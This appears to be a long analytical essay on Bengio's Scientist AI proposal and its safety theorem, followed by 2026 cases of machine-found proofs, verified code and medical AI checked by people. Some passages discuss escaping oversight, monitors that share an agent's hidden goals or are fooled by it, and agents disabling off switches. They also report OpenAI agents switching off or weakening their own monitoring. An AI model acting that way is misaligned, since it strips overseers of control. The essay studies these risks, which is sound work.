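A perfectly trained network would match the posterior exactly, but real training stops short of that, so the network always makes some mistakes. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* examines how likely these mistakes are to combine into something serious. The paper counts a predictor as dangerous if using it, even with the harm check in place, would raise the log-odds of a chosen harm by more than a set limit compared with refusing every question. Its safety argument is meant for harms that need many coordinated mistakes, such as an escape from human oversight.

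Bengio explained the idea with the game of Go. If only one move in a hundred is good enough at each turn, and a win takes about a hundred such moves, then random play wins with a probability of 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. In a similar example from the July paper, a predictor checks the messages of a mental-health chatbot. To do severe harm to 100 users, it might have to approve 100 harmful messages to each. If one predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000 mistakes.

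The theorem itself doesn't assume that mistakes are independent. It sorts predictors into bands by how far they are from the target. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's internal numbers are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training raises that share within a band. At every stage of training,

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

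In the proof, training multiplies the starting share within each band by at most C_bad, and that starting share is at most R_shell. The overall chance is an average over the bands, so it is at most C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that R_shell is 2⁻⁴⁰, the chance that 40 fair coins all land heads. If C_bad is 10⁶, the chance of a dangerous predictor is at most about one in a million. If C_bad is 10¹², the upper limit is about 91 per cent, which is almost no assurance. The theorem holds in both cases because it requires only that C_bad be finite, so how much assurance it provides depends on the sizes of C_bad and R_shell.

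R_shell might be much larger than the chatbot example suggests, because a single cause can produce many of a network's mistakes. For instance, a network that had learned to treat any friendly message as safe could make all 10,000 mistakes because of that one fault. If one predictor in a million in some band had the fault, R_shell would be at least 10⁻⁶, however many mistakes the harm required. A learned optimiser with a harmful aim would be another such cause. Bengio and his colleagues reply that a harmful plan needs a particular pattern of mistakes, whatever produces it, and that few possible patterns would work. They acknowledge that dangerous predictors could be much more common if the harmful mistakes coincide with changes that barely affect the training score.

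C_bad is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that training makes some very rare abilities almost certain. Almost every well-trained language model can translate French, for example, though almost no random network can. Training produces this ability because it improves the score, but C_bad compares only predictors with similar scores. The researchers argue that training should not favour the dangerous ones among these, because its rules exclude any signal about consequences. Training could still favour them by accident, so the researchers suggest experiments to check whether anything that guides training also predicts which networks would behave dangerously.

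Such experiments could show that a proposed value is too low, but they couldn't prove it right. Random networks almost never predict well, so researchers can't find what share of good predictors is dangerous by sampling networks at random.

### Proofs and premises

| Claim | Status in the July 2026 paper |
|---|---|
| The limit on dangerous predictors follows from its premises | Proved |
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
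| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of accuracy | Argued, with no measured value |
| Training doesn't make them much more common | Assumed, with supporting arguments |
| The network approaches the posterior on the questions people will ask | Assumed |
| Statements keep their intended meaning | Assumed, and open to testing |
| The ideal posterior would be safe behind the harm check | Assumed, to be checked for each use |

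The last premise is needed because many small risks can add up. Suppose the code releases any answer that adds less than 0.01 to the log-odds of harm. If a thousand answers each add almost that much, and the effects accumulate, the log-odds rise by nearly 10, which multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000. A one-in-a-million risk would become roughly 2 per cent, even though every answer passed. The paper suggests an overall risk budget shared between answers but leaves the details for later.

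LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem doesn't establish this. A program that answers "50 per cent" to every question is consequence-invariant and can't coordinate a harmful plan, but it is useless. The case for accuracy depends on further premises, including enough data, enough computing power and a network that interprets the questions correctly. Withholding risky answers also means withholding some that would have been useful.

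The paper's argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor, honest mistakes, or agents built on top of the predictor. The exclusion of honest mistakes is broad because the paper measures danger by what the posterior implies, not by what is true. If nothing in the data suggests that a new chemical is poisonous, a predictor that calls it safe has worked as intended, even if the chemical later kills people. The argument also excludes several predictors working together, questions that attackers design to mislead the system, and rigged starting assumptions.

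Of the excluded risks, misuse worries Bengio most. In April he told 80,000 Hours that a catastrophe caused by people using AI to concentrate power was probably more likely than one caused by loss of control, partly because he now saw a way to avoid loss of control.

### Knowledge that never reaches words

Suppose a network has learned from medical papers that a popular drug doesn't help. If someone asks about the drug, the network may just predict what a doctor would say. Its developers can't correct it, because they don't know the answer. Paul Christiano and colleagues described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

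Bengio would fix this by having the network name its hidden variables in ordinary language. A user could then ask about a variable such as "the drug reduces deaths" in the form reserved for facts. Bengio treats a probability near 1 as "true", one near 0 as "false", and anything in between as "unknown". He argues that, with enough data and computing power, the network might still withhold what it knows by replying "unknown", but its confident answers would be trustworthy. That would be enough for a safety check, because operators could treat "unknown" as a reason to refuse.

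Most questions about harm concern uncertain future events, so their answers aren't yet true or false. Bengio therefore asks about the probability of the event. For a given set of data, the statement that the posterior probability of an accident lies between 1 and 2 per cent is either true or false, so the same argument applies to it.

The network might still have beliefs that it can't put into words, and the July paper acknowledges that this problem is only partly solved. The researchers argue that a hidden belief can cause the harms they consider only by producing many wrong safety estimates, and that their theorem already limits the chance of that. So if the network does hide a belief, safety again depends on R_shell and C_bad.

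When a listener asked Bengio which part of his plan might be hardest, he said that the meanings of the hidden variables might drift. For example, "this drug is safe" could come to mean "nobody has reported that this drug is harmful". The network would then give confident, consistent but wrong answers about new drugs. He proposed comparing its use of words with that of an ordinary language model. The July paper adds tests with paraphrases, translations and contradictions, which should expose a variable that has drifted alone but would be less likely to expose related variables that have drifted together.

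### Learning causes without experiments

A system that only studies records may mistake a correlation for a cause. Suppose 5 per cent of people who take a vitamin have heart attacks, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. The vitamin may protect them, or richer people may both buy more vitamins and have healthier hearts. More records of the same kind can't show which explanation is right, but an experiment that gives the vitamin to people at random can. Critics conclude that Scientist AI will fall behind systems that learn by acting.

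The objection is right about the vitamin records, but text also includes the results of randomised trials, program runs and other experiments that people have already carried out. Some causal assumptions are also easy to justify, such as that causes come before their effects. Bengio would add records of what AI agents did and what happened next, so that his system could learn from their experience without acting itself. When Wiblin pointed out that knowledgeable models had once struggled to use a web page, Bengio replied that such records would teach the necessary skills.

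The system could recommend new experiments for questions that past experiments have not answered. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and test A has a 90 per cent chance of a positive result if the first is right and a 10 per cent chance if the second is right. On average, running test A provides 0.53 bits of information about which theory is right. If the chances for test B are 60 and 40 per cent, it provides only 0.03 bits. A predictor can calculate both figures without preferring either theory, and people can then decide whether test A is safe to run.

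As Gwern argued, an agent would still learn faster in fields where it is easy to try things. Scientist AI can receive the results of its recommendations as input straight away, but its network can learn from them only in a later round of training. The objection is therefore stronger as an argument that Scientist AI would struggle to compete with agents than as an argument that there are things it could never know.

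### If the best plan is to build an agent

Another objection, an old one, is that an honest adviser might recommend something dangerous. If someone asks how to cure cancer, the best plan might begin with building a superintelligent agent.

Bengio's predictor gives probabilities for statements, so a person or the surrounding code has to propose any plan. Suppose a user asks how likely a cure is within ten years if a laboratory builds such an agent, and the predictor's answer is 80 per cent. Before releasing that answer, the code checks how much doing so would raise the chance of a catastrophe. If the chance would rise from 1 per cent to 30 per cent, for example because the laboratory would then build the agent, the log-odds rise by 3.7 and the code withholds the answer.

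This works if the network can estimate the danger. But nobody has records of what superintelligent agents do, so the network may underestimate the risk by mistake. The paper also doesn't cover users who remove the check. The design can therefore stop a well-run system from recommending an agent that it predicts is dangerous, but the system could still recommend a dangerous agent if it underestimates the risk.

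### Checking agents that other companies build

LawZero's first planned product is a predictor that checks other companies' agents. Before an agent runs a command, the predictor estimates the chance that the command will cause harm, and separate software blocks it if the chance is too high. If an agent tried to switch off its own monitoring, as an OpenAI agent did in October 2026, the predictor would check that command before it could run.

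Bengio sees a weakness in both kinds of monitor that companies use now. A cleverer agent may easily fool a small network, while a large language model may have the same hidden goals as the agent it watches. He compares the large model to a prison guard whom the prisoners can corrupt. Wiblin noted that, at the time of the interview, Anthropic was using its Mythos model to monitor Mythos. A predictor trained differently would at least be less likely to share an agent's faults.

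The cost of such a monitor is unclear. Bengio said it would need less computing than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm, but he warned that an agent can defeat a monitor less intelligent than itself. When Wiblin suggested that an equally capable monitor would roughly double the cost of computing, Bengio agreed.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

In the same interview, Bengio said he had focused too much on non-agentic systems when presenting his work, while the world was demanding agents. He now planned to turn the predictor into an agent. The system would estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use those estimates to decide what to do. Wiblin recalled critics objecting that an oracle would be too easy to convert in this way. Bengio replied that he meant to do something like that while preserving the safety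 guarantees.

This wasn't a complete change of plan, since Bengio's April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, had already described non-agentic AI as a possible path to safe agents. But the change was still a substantial concession to Tallinn, who had argued in 2011 that a short program could turn Karnofsky's tool into an agent, and to Gwern, who expected customers to want agents. Bengio's design may show that prediction and action can be separate parts of a machine, but he no longer expects people to be satisfied with prediction alone.

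A system that searches through actions, unlike one that only answers questions, can also choose harmful plans that the network wrongly approves. Suppose the network approves one harmful plan in a thousand. If the system considers 10,000 harmful plans, about ten will pass. If cheating also makes those plans look the most effective, the system will choose one of them, even though the network judged 99.9 per cent of the harmful plans correctly. An agent that someone else had trained against the network's safety check could find such errors even faster.

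Bengio proposes using one network both to choose actions and to judge harm, and training the two uses together. The network would also estimate how reliable its answers are. Training would then keep the system from favouring actions whose safety estimate is uncertain, and the check would reject them. This doesn't help when the network gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Bengio said the formal guarantee doesn't depend on the uncertainty estimates. The guarantee is that the agent has an exponentially small chance of achieving a difficult, harmful goal, and it comes from the same kind of mathematics as the argument about predictors.

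The July paper doesn't prove this. It leaves the safety of agents built on the predictor to future work, and LawZero described such agents that month as a current research direction.

The agent would also need a better definition of harm than the predictor does. The paper says that a definition able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole problem of making AI do what people intend, but that the predictor can manage with an imperfect one because only the harm check uses it. An agent that searches for the most effective action does optimise against the definition. If the safety goal doesn't mention the off switch, for example, the agent may find that disabling the switch helps the user. Bengio hopes that ordinary language will help, because the network can consider several meanings of "harm" and reject an action that looks risky under any plausible one. This is a better answer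 than Karnofsky had in 2011, although Bengio's proposal also faces more of the problem.

### Whether it can arrive in time

According to *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), critics fear that Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter because leading AI is advancing so fast and costs so much to match. In April, Bengio thought the engineering might take another year or two. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in one year and a hundredfold in two.

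Bengio replies by proposing to start with an imperfect predictor. Even if it didn't meet all the theorem's conditions, it could still be a useful check on agents and might gain time for a better version. He also expects companies to be able to reuse their existing networks and most of their data and methods, since the main changes would be to the training objective and the data format.

Wiblin suggested that safety researchers might do more good by improving current methods. If this could cut the risk of disaster from 50 per cent to 10, it would be worth four times as much as cutting it from 10 to zero. Bengio answered that people could do both, and that his research would cost a fraction of what companies already spend. The comparison also holds only if current methods keep working on more capable systems, which Bengio doubts. He doesn't claim to know they will fail, but considers even a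 1 per cent chance of disaster unacceptable.

Bengio also thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than its rivals, because it has to break its reasoning into statements that it can check against one another. Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would then have a strong reason to build it themselves. Bengio replied that the companies hadn't yet seen his mathematics and were too busy competing to try a different method.

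LawZero plans two kinds of experiment to measure whether its new training method reduces deception and whether it also reduces ability. In the first, it would train models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size, trained on the same data. In the second, it would take a larger pretrained model and continue training it with the new method. The second approach would be cheaper and closer to something people could use, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply.

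Bengio said in April that most of the openly available models his team tried in its early work did worse on standard tests after even a little further training of any kind. He suspected their developers had fitted them too closely to those tests. If so, a lower score after Scientist AI training wouldn't necessarily mean the method had made the model less able.

Money is another constraint. Bengio said LawZero had raised about $35 million from donors and hoped to get hundreds of millions from governments, but training a full-scale model from scratch would take billions. The Logic's *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* reports that LawZero has won a major grant from the Gates Foundation and will get support from the Canadian government, though it couldn't say how much it was seeking. On 27 July LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing resources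 for training and testing the main parts of Scientist AI.

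## 2026: problems solved by machines whose answers people check

Nobody has trained Scientist AI at full scale, but in 2026 people were already using powerful machines to solve problems while keeping the final decision for themselves. How much they could rely on an answer depended mostly on how well they could check it. A computer can check every step of a formal proof. A doctor can check a prescription, though slowly and not always correctly. If the question is how to run an economy for the next 30 years, nobody can find out in time whether the answer is right.

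### From a proof to a checked proof in a day

Waves sometimes combine into a very high peak. The local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, is roughly that such focusing can't last, so waves are much less concentrated at a typical moment than at the worst one. It implies two other central conjectures of mathematical analysis, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how little space one needs to turn a needle around. Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025.

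On 18 October 2026 an OpenAI model proved local smoothing in every dimension, which also settles the other two conjectures in every dimension. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* by 杨 (2026) identifies a new auxiliary equation as the key to the proof. OpenAI had a version of the proof in the proof-checking language Lean the next day, and has published both the original and the Lean version.

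A Lean file contains a statement and its proof. Suppose someone wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. They first define a number as even if it equals *k* + *k* for some whole number *k*. Then they write the steps. If the first number is *k* + *k* and the second is *m* + *m*, their sum is (*k* + *m*) + (*k* + *m*), which has the required form. Lean checks whether each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the earlier steps, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. A small part of the program, called the kernel, makes the final check, so people don't have to trust the much larger software that helped write the proof.

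When a proof is checked in Lean, people don't have to trust its author either. OpenAI published ten other results in August, and its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that the model that found the arguments also wrote their Lean certificates. A model's written review of its own work would be worth little, but Lean applies the same rules to everybody's proofs. In February, by contrast, OpenAI had released attempts at a set of research problems without formal proofs. After feedback from experts, it could report only that at least five of the attempts had a high chance of being correct.

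OpenAI's October announcement included two results with formal proofs and one without. Along with the local smoothing result, OpenAI published a Lean-checked disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely accepted assumption about how slow any algorithm must be on certain logic puzzles. Hundreds of papers had relied on that assumption. The third result was an existence proof for quantum chromodynamics, the physical theory of the force that binds atomic nuclei. OpenAI relied on human reviewers to check this proof, including a Nobel prizewinner in physics, and they had not finished when it was announced.

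### Proving the intended theorem

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Lee (2026) explains in *(auto)formalization, but why* that a proof assistant establishes a formal statement relative to its axioms and assumptions. A valid proof can therefore be a proof of the wrong statement. For example, when Lean is working with whole numbers starting at zero, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 because negative numbers aren't available. Anyone who forgets this can prove a different theorem about subtraction from the one they intended. Contradictory assumptions are worse because they allow any conclusion to be proved. A theorem that assumes an even prime number greater than 2 can conclude anything about it, since no such number exists.

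People therefore have to read the statement, but this can be much less work than reading the proof. One of OpenAI's October results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of these zeros has a real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement takes only nine lines, which a mathematician can check in an afternoon regardless of who or what wrote the proof. Because the statement is so short and uses the definition of the function from Lean's standard mathematical library, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, see little room for rigging.

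Other questions are harder to state precisely. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of open problems, some of them ambiguous. Thomas Bloom, who collects the problems on a website, had to decide on the most sensible version of each (Quanta Magazine, 2026). A machine could prove a statement that matches Erdős's wording without answering the question he meant to ask.

A formal theorem can also cover less than the paper it comes with. In papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing "exotic" spheres, which match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the theorem proved in Lean is only that the conjecture is false, which requires just one such sphere. The papers conclude that there are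 infinitely many. The formal proof also uses a different argument from the lead paper, so it settles the conjecture without confirming the paper's argument.

### Thirty-two problems in six months

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. AI didn't produce all of these without help. The Riemann hypothesis itself, perhaps the most famous problem on any such list, fell on 20 November to Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models.

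The largest batch of results came on 6 October, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems. Leech and colleagues report that the company had tried about 4,000, so the model failed on more than nine in ten. Where a program checks the answers, failures like these waste little except computing time. But only 42 per cent of the 372 results came with a complete Lean proof. Within four days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. By then, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The release also included a 62-page answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions. The answer relies on two other papers from the same release, so anyone checking it by hand has to check all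 three.

Formal proofs are quickly becoming easier to produce. Lee recalls that a large team took ten years to formalise Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, the mathematician Scott Armstrong (2026) reports that he and his collaborators used AI to formalise a famous theorem about fluid flow in roughly 48 hours and a 145-page paper in about 36. The formal proofs are far too long to read. The one for the fluid theorem is 414,000 lines of code, and Epoch AI describes an 18-page paper whose Lean version runs to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the paper used a deep result that Lean's library didn't yet contain.

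Mathematicians can therefore know that a theorem is true long before they know why. Henry Yuen had worked for years on one of the problems that OpenAI solved in August. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed that the proof was correct because there was a Lean version, but he expected to need time to digest it and found the model's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque". OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the company's manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI has asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

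This partly answers Yudkowsky's old worry that a machine couldn't explain its plan to people who could never have found it. In mathematics, people can accept the answer first and look for the explanation afterwards, often with another machine's help. OpenAI's October release included a proof that certain troublesome zeros don't exist. Mathematicians then competed to simplify it, and Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that one version is only three pages long. Bryce Kerr, who wrote another, generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI for the main idea, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck.

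These theorems are limited evidence, though, that machines can solve human problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some uses to follow once people understood the ideas, as has often happened in mathematics.

It is also debatable which people kept the decisions. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", and that an advisory group whose guidance OpenAI cited had said companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. Aaronson notes that many people mocked the quoted sentence, and mathematicians have never needed permission to solve a problem. But OpenAI chose which 4,000 problems to try and when to publish, which no proof checker can decide, and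 the people whose careers depended on those problems had little say.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about its methods

Supporters of tool AI would like to know whether the machines that found these proofs had goals. Published accounts describe very different amounts of effort. In September, according to The Next Web, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The ten August solutions together used about $2,000 worth of text generation. In May, a general-purpose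 reasoning model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI had neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor placed it in a scaffold that searched through proof strategies.

Much else is unknown. Only ten of the 372 October results came with OpenAI's prompts and summaries of the model's attempts. Leech and colleagues object to calling the summaries "reasoning traces", since they are compressed accounts of what the model did. The result about the zeta function didn't come from the standard procedure, and the release gives no figure for the extra computing it took. For local smoothing, the dates and the main idea are public, but not how many agents worked on the proof, what they tried first, whether they ran code, or how OpenAI had trained them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add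 up* (2026) reported in November that the company's lack of transparency was still causing problems.

The public evidence fits goal-directed systems better than pure predictors. Developers generally train reasoning models by rewarding correct results, and a model that spends three hours on a problem has plenty of time to abandon one approach and try another. Supporters of tool AI can reasonably argue that a program that can only search for proofs has a harmless aim, because the aim, like a chess engine's, concerns only a formal world of symbols. The argument is weaker for a general-purpose model, which can also write emails and run commands.

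The results are strong evidence that people can safely use a machine's answers to bounded questions if a program can check them, but almost no evidence that a machine without goals could have found those answers. The check also covers only the answer, so an agent could weaken its monitoring while it works, as OpenAI's coding agents did in October, and still produce a correct proof.

### Programs that come with a proof

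The same method can work for software. Max Tegmark and his co-authors call it "vericoding" when a model writes a program together with a proof that the program meets a formal specification. The name contrasts with "vibe coding", in which a user describes a program in ordinary language and hopes that the result works.

Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. People write the specification, a model writes the program and the proof, and a checker accepts them only if the program meets the specification for every possible list. Ordinary tests would try perhaps a few hundred lists. But if the specification requires only that the numbers come out in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. The specification also has to require that the output contains exactly the numbers in the input. People still have to get the specification right, just as they have to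 check the statement of a theorem.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, tested ordinary language models on 12,504 such specifications in *A benchmark for vericoding*. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verified programs, 44 per cent in Verus, which verifies programs in the widely used language Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean. Each language had a different set of tasks, so these figures aren't directly comparable. On an older Dafny test, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year, and models have improved a great deal since.

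Even the lowest of these success rates can be useful, because the checker rejects faulty programs before anyone runs them. If each attempt had an independent 27 per cent chance of success, a model would produce a verified program within ten attempts about 96 per cent of the time. The real chance is lower, since a model that fails once on a hard task will probably fail on it again. When every attempt fails, the user gets no program rather than a faulty one. Programs from a model with a hidden aim would have to pass the same checker, which makes this approach attractive to people who doubt that anyone can certify a trained network's aims.

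A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. A verified sorting program may still be too slow, or leave private data where another program can read it, if nobody wrote a requirement about speed or privacy. Two lines are enough to specify sorting, but nobody has a complete specification for a web browser or a hospital's record system, and people often discover what they want from such software only by using it. Engineers can still specify the most important requirements, such as that no user can open another patient's file, and proving that the software meets them would remove many of the flaws that attackers exploit.

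### Mammograms and acne prescriptions

No program can verify a diagnosis in this way. In Sweden's breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram independently. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. The trial's interim results showed a 44 per cent reduction in the number of readings.

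*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 per cent for two radiologists without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers detected may therefore have been slow-growing ones that would otherwise have been found at the next screening.

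This is close to what Karnofsky had in mind in 2012. The program calculates and displays, and a person decides whether to call the woman back. Further tests reveal a false alarm within weeks, but a missed cancer may not show for a year or two, so a radiologist looking at an image with a low score has no quick way to tell that the score is wrong. The trial makes the system trustworthy, because researchers waited for the outcomes and compared two large groups. However, the program didn't work alone in either group, so the trial can't show how much the radiologists contributed. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, when an AI outperformed people, their involvement made its results worse on average.

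*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a Utah pilot that began on 5 October, in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions after it has made them, and from then on they check a weekly sample. The system is therefore a tool that proposes prescriptions until the 101st patient, when it becomes a narrow agent that issues them itself.

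If the physician finds no mistakes in the first 100 cases, the real rate of mistakes is unlikely to be much above 3 per cent, because at that rate a run of 100 clean cases would happen only about one time in 20. The result gives little information about lower rates. After 500 clean cases, the figure falls to 0.6 per cent. To rule out a mistake that happens once in 10,000 cases with the same confidence, physicians would need about 30,000 clean cases. The weekly sample is weaker still, because if one prescription in 500 is wrong, a physician who checks 20 a week will take about 25 weeks on average to find one.

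These odds are acceptable for acne because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that go on the skin. The list limits the damage in advance, like the short lists of answers that Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed for oracles, so people can check less. The same schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy. Gwern expected the burden of human review to drive people out of such decisions, and the schedule reduces that burden by removing most of the review on a timetable. Removing review is sensible if the record justifies it, but regulators can't learn from the first 500 cases how the AI will handle a patient unlike any of them, or how a later version of the model will perform.

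### Advice that nobody can check in time

In all these cases people eventually learn whether the machine was right. Suppose instead that a treasury asks how to change taxes and pensions so that the country will be richer and its debts manageable in 30 years. Officials can check the arithmetic, and a program could verify that the plan is consistent with an economic model. Neither check shows whether the model is right about the next 30 years. The country will also follow only one plan, so there will be no comparison group like the one in Sweden. If things go badly, a defender of the machine can claim that they would have gone worse without its advice.

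The treasury can't build a record like Utah's either. If each economic policy takes ten years to judge and a government tries five at a time, the government will need 200 years to see 100 outcomes. By then both the economy and the machine will be very different.

Officials can still read the plan and reject it, but their approval may be weak evidence that the plan is sound. Suppose 90 per cent of a machine's plans are sound. If officials can't tell the difference and approve 80 per cent of both the sound and the unsound plans, then 90 per cent of the plans they approve are sound, the same as if they had chosen at random. If they instead reject 60 per cent of the unsound ones, the share rises to about 95 per cent. If a proof checker rejects every invalid proof, all the proofs it accepts are valid. A human signature on every decision looks like control in all three cases, but in the first it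 discards a fifth of the sound plans without making the approved ones any more likely to be sound.

Training is also harder when answers can't be checked soon. Developers can reward a model for a proof that Lean accepts or a program that meets its specification. For now, only a reader can judge a 30-year plan, so training can reward only what the reader finds convincing. More computing power won't by itself show how such plans turn out.

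People can recover some of the loss by turning part of the question into something they can check. The treasury could ask the machine to forecast next year's tax revenue under each plan. It could also try a reform in one region, or prefer policies that a later government can reverse. A central bank or an army could use similar methods for some of its decisions. But a good one-year forecast is weak evidence of how a plan will perform in thirty years, a regional trial misses effects that appear only when the whole country changes, and some of the best policies, such as building a railway, are hard to undo.

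Asking several machines to criticise one another's plans would expose careless mistakes, and it helps most when the critics can point to something a person can check. It helps much less when they all learned from the same books and share the same false belief about how economies grow.

Some good plans will be ones that only the machine can evaluate. In Go, some moves that experts would have rejected turned out to be brilliant, and the players found out within hours. A government that accepts only plans its own experts can evaluate will reject the economic equivalent of those moves and lose much of the benefit of consulting a superintelligence. If it accepts such plans anyway, it is relying on the machine's honesty and competence, because its officials can't check the plans they sign.
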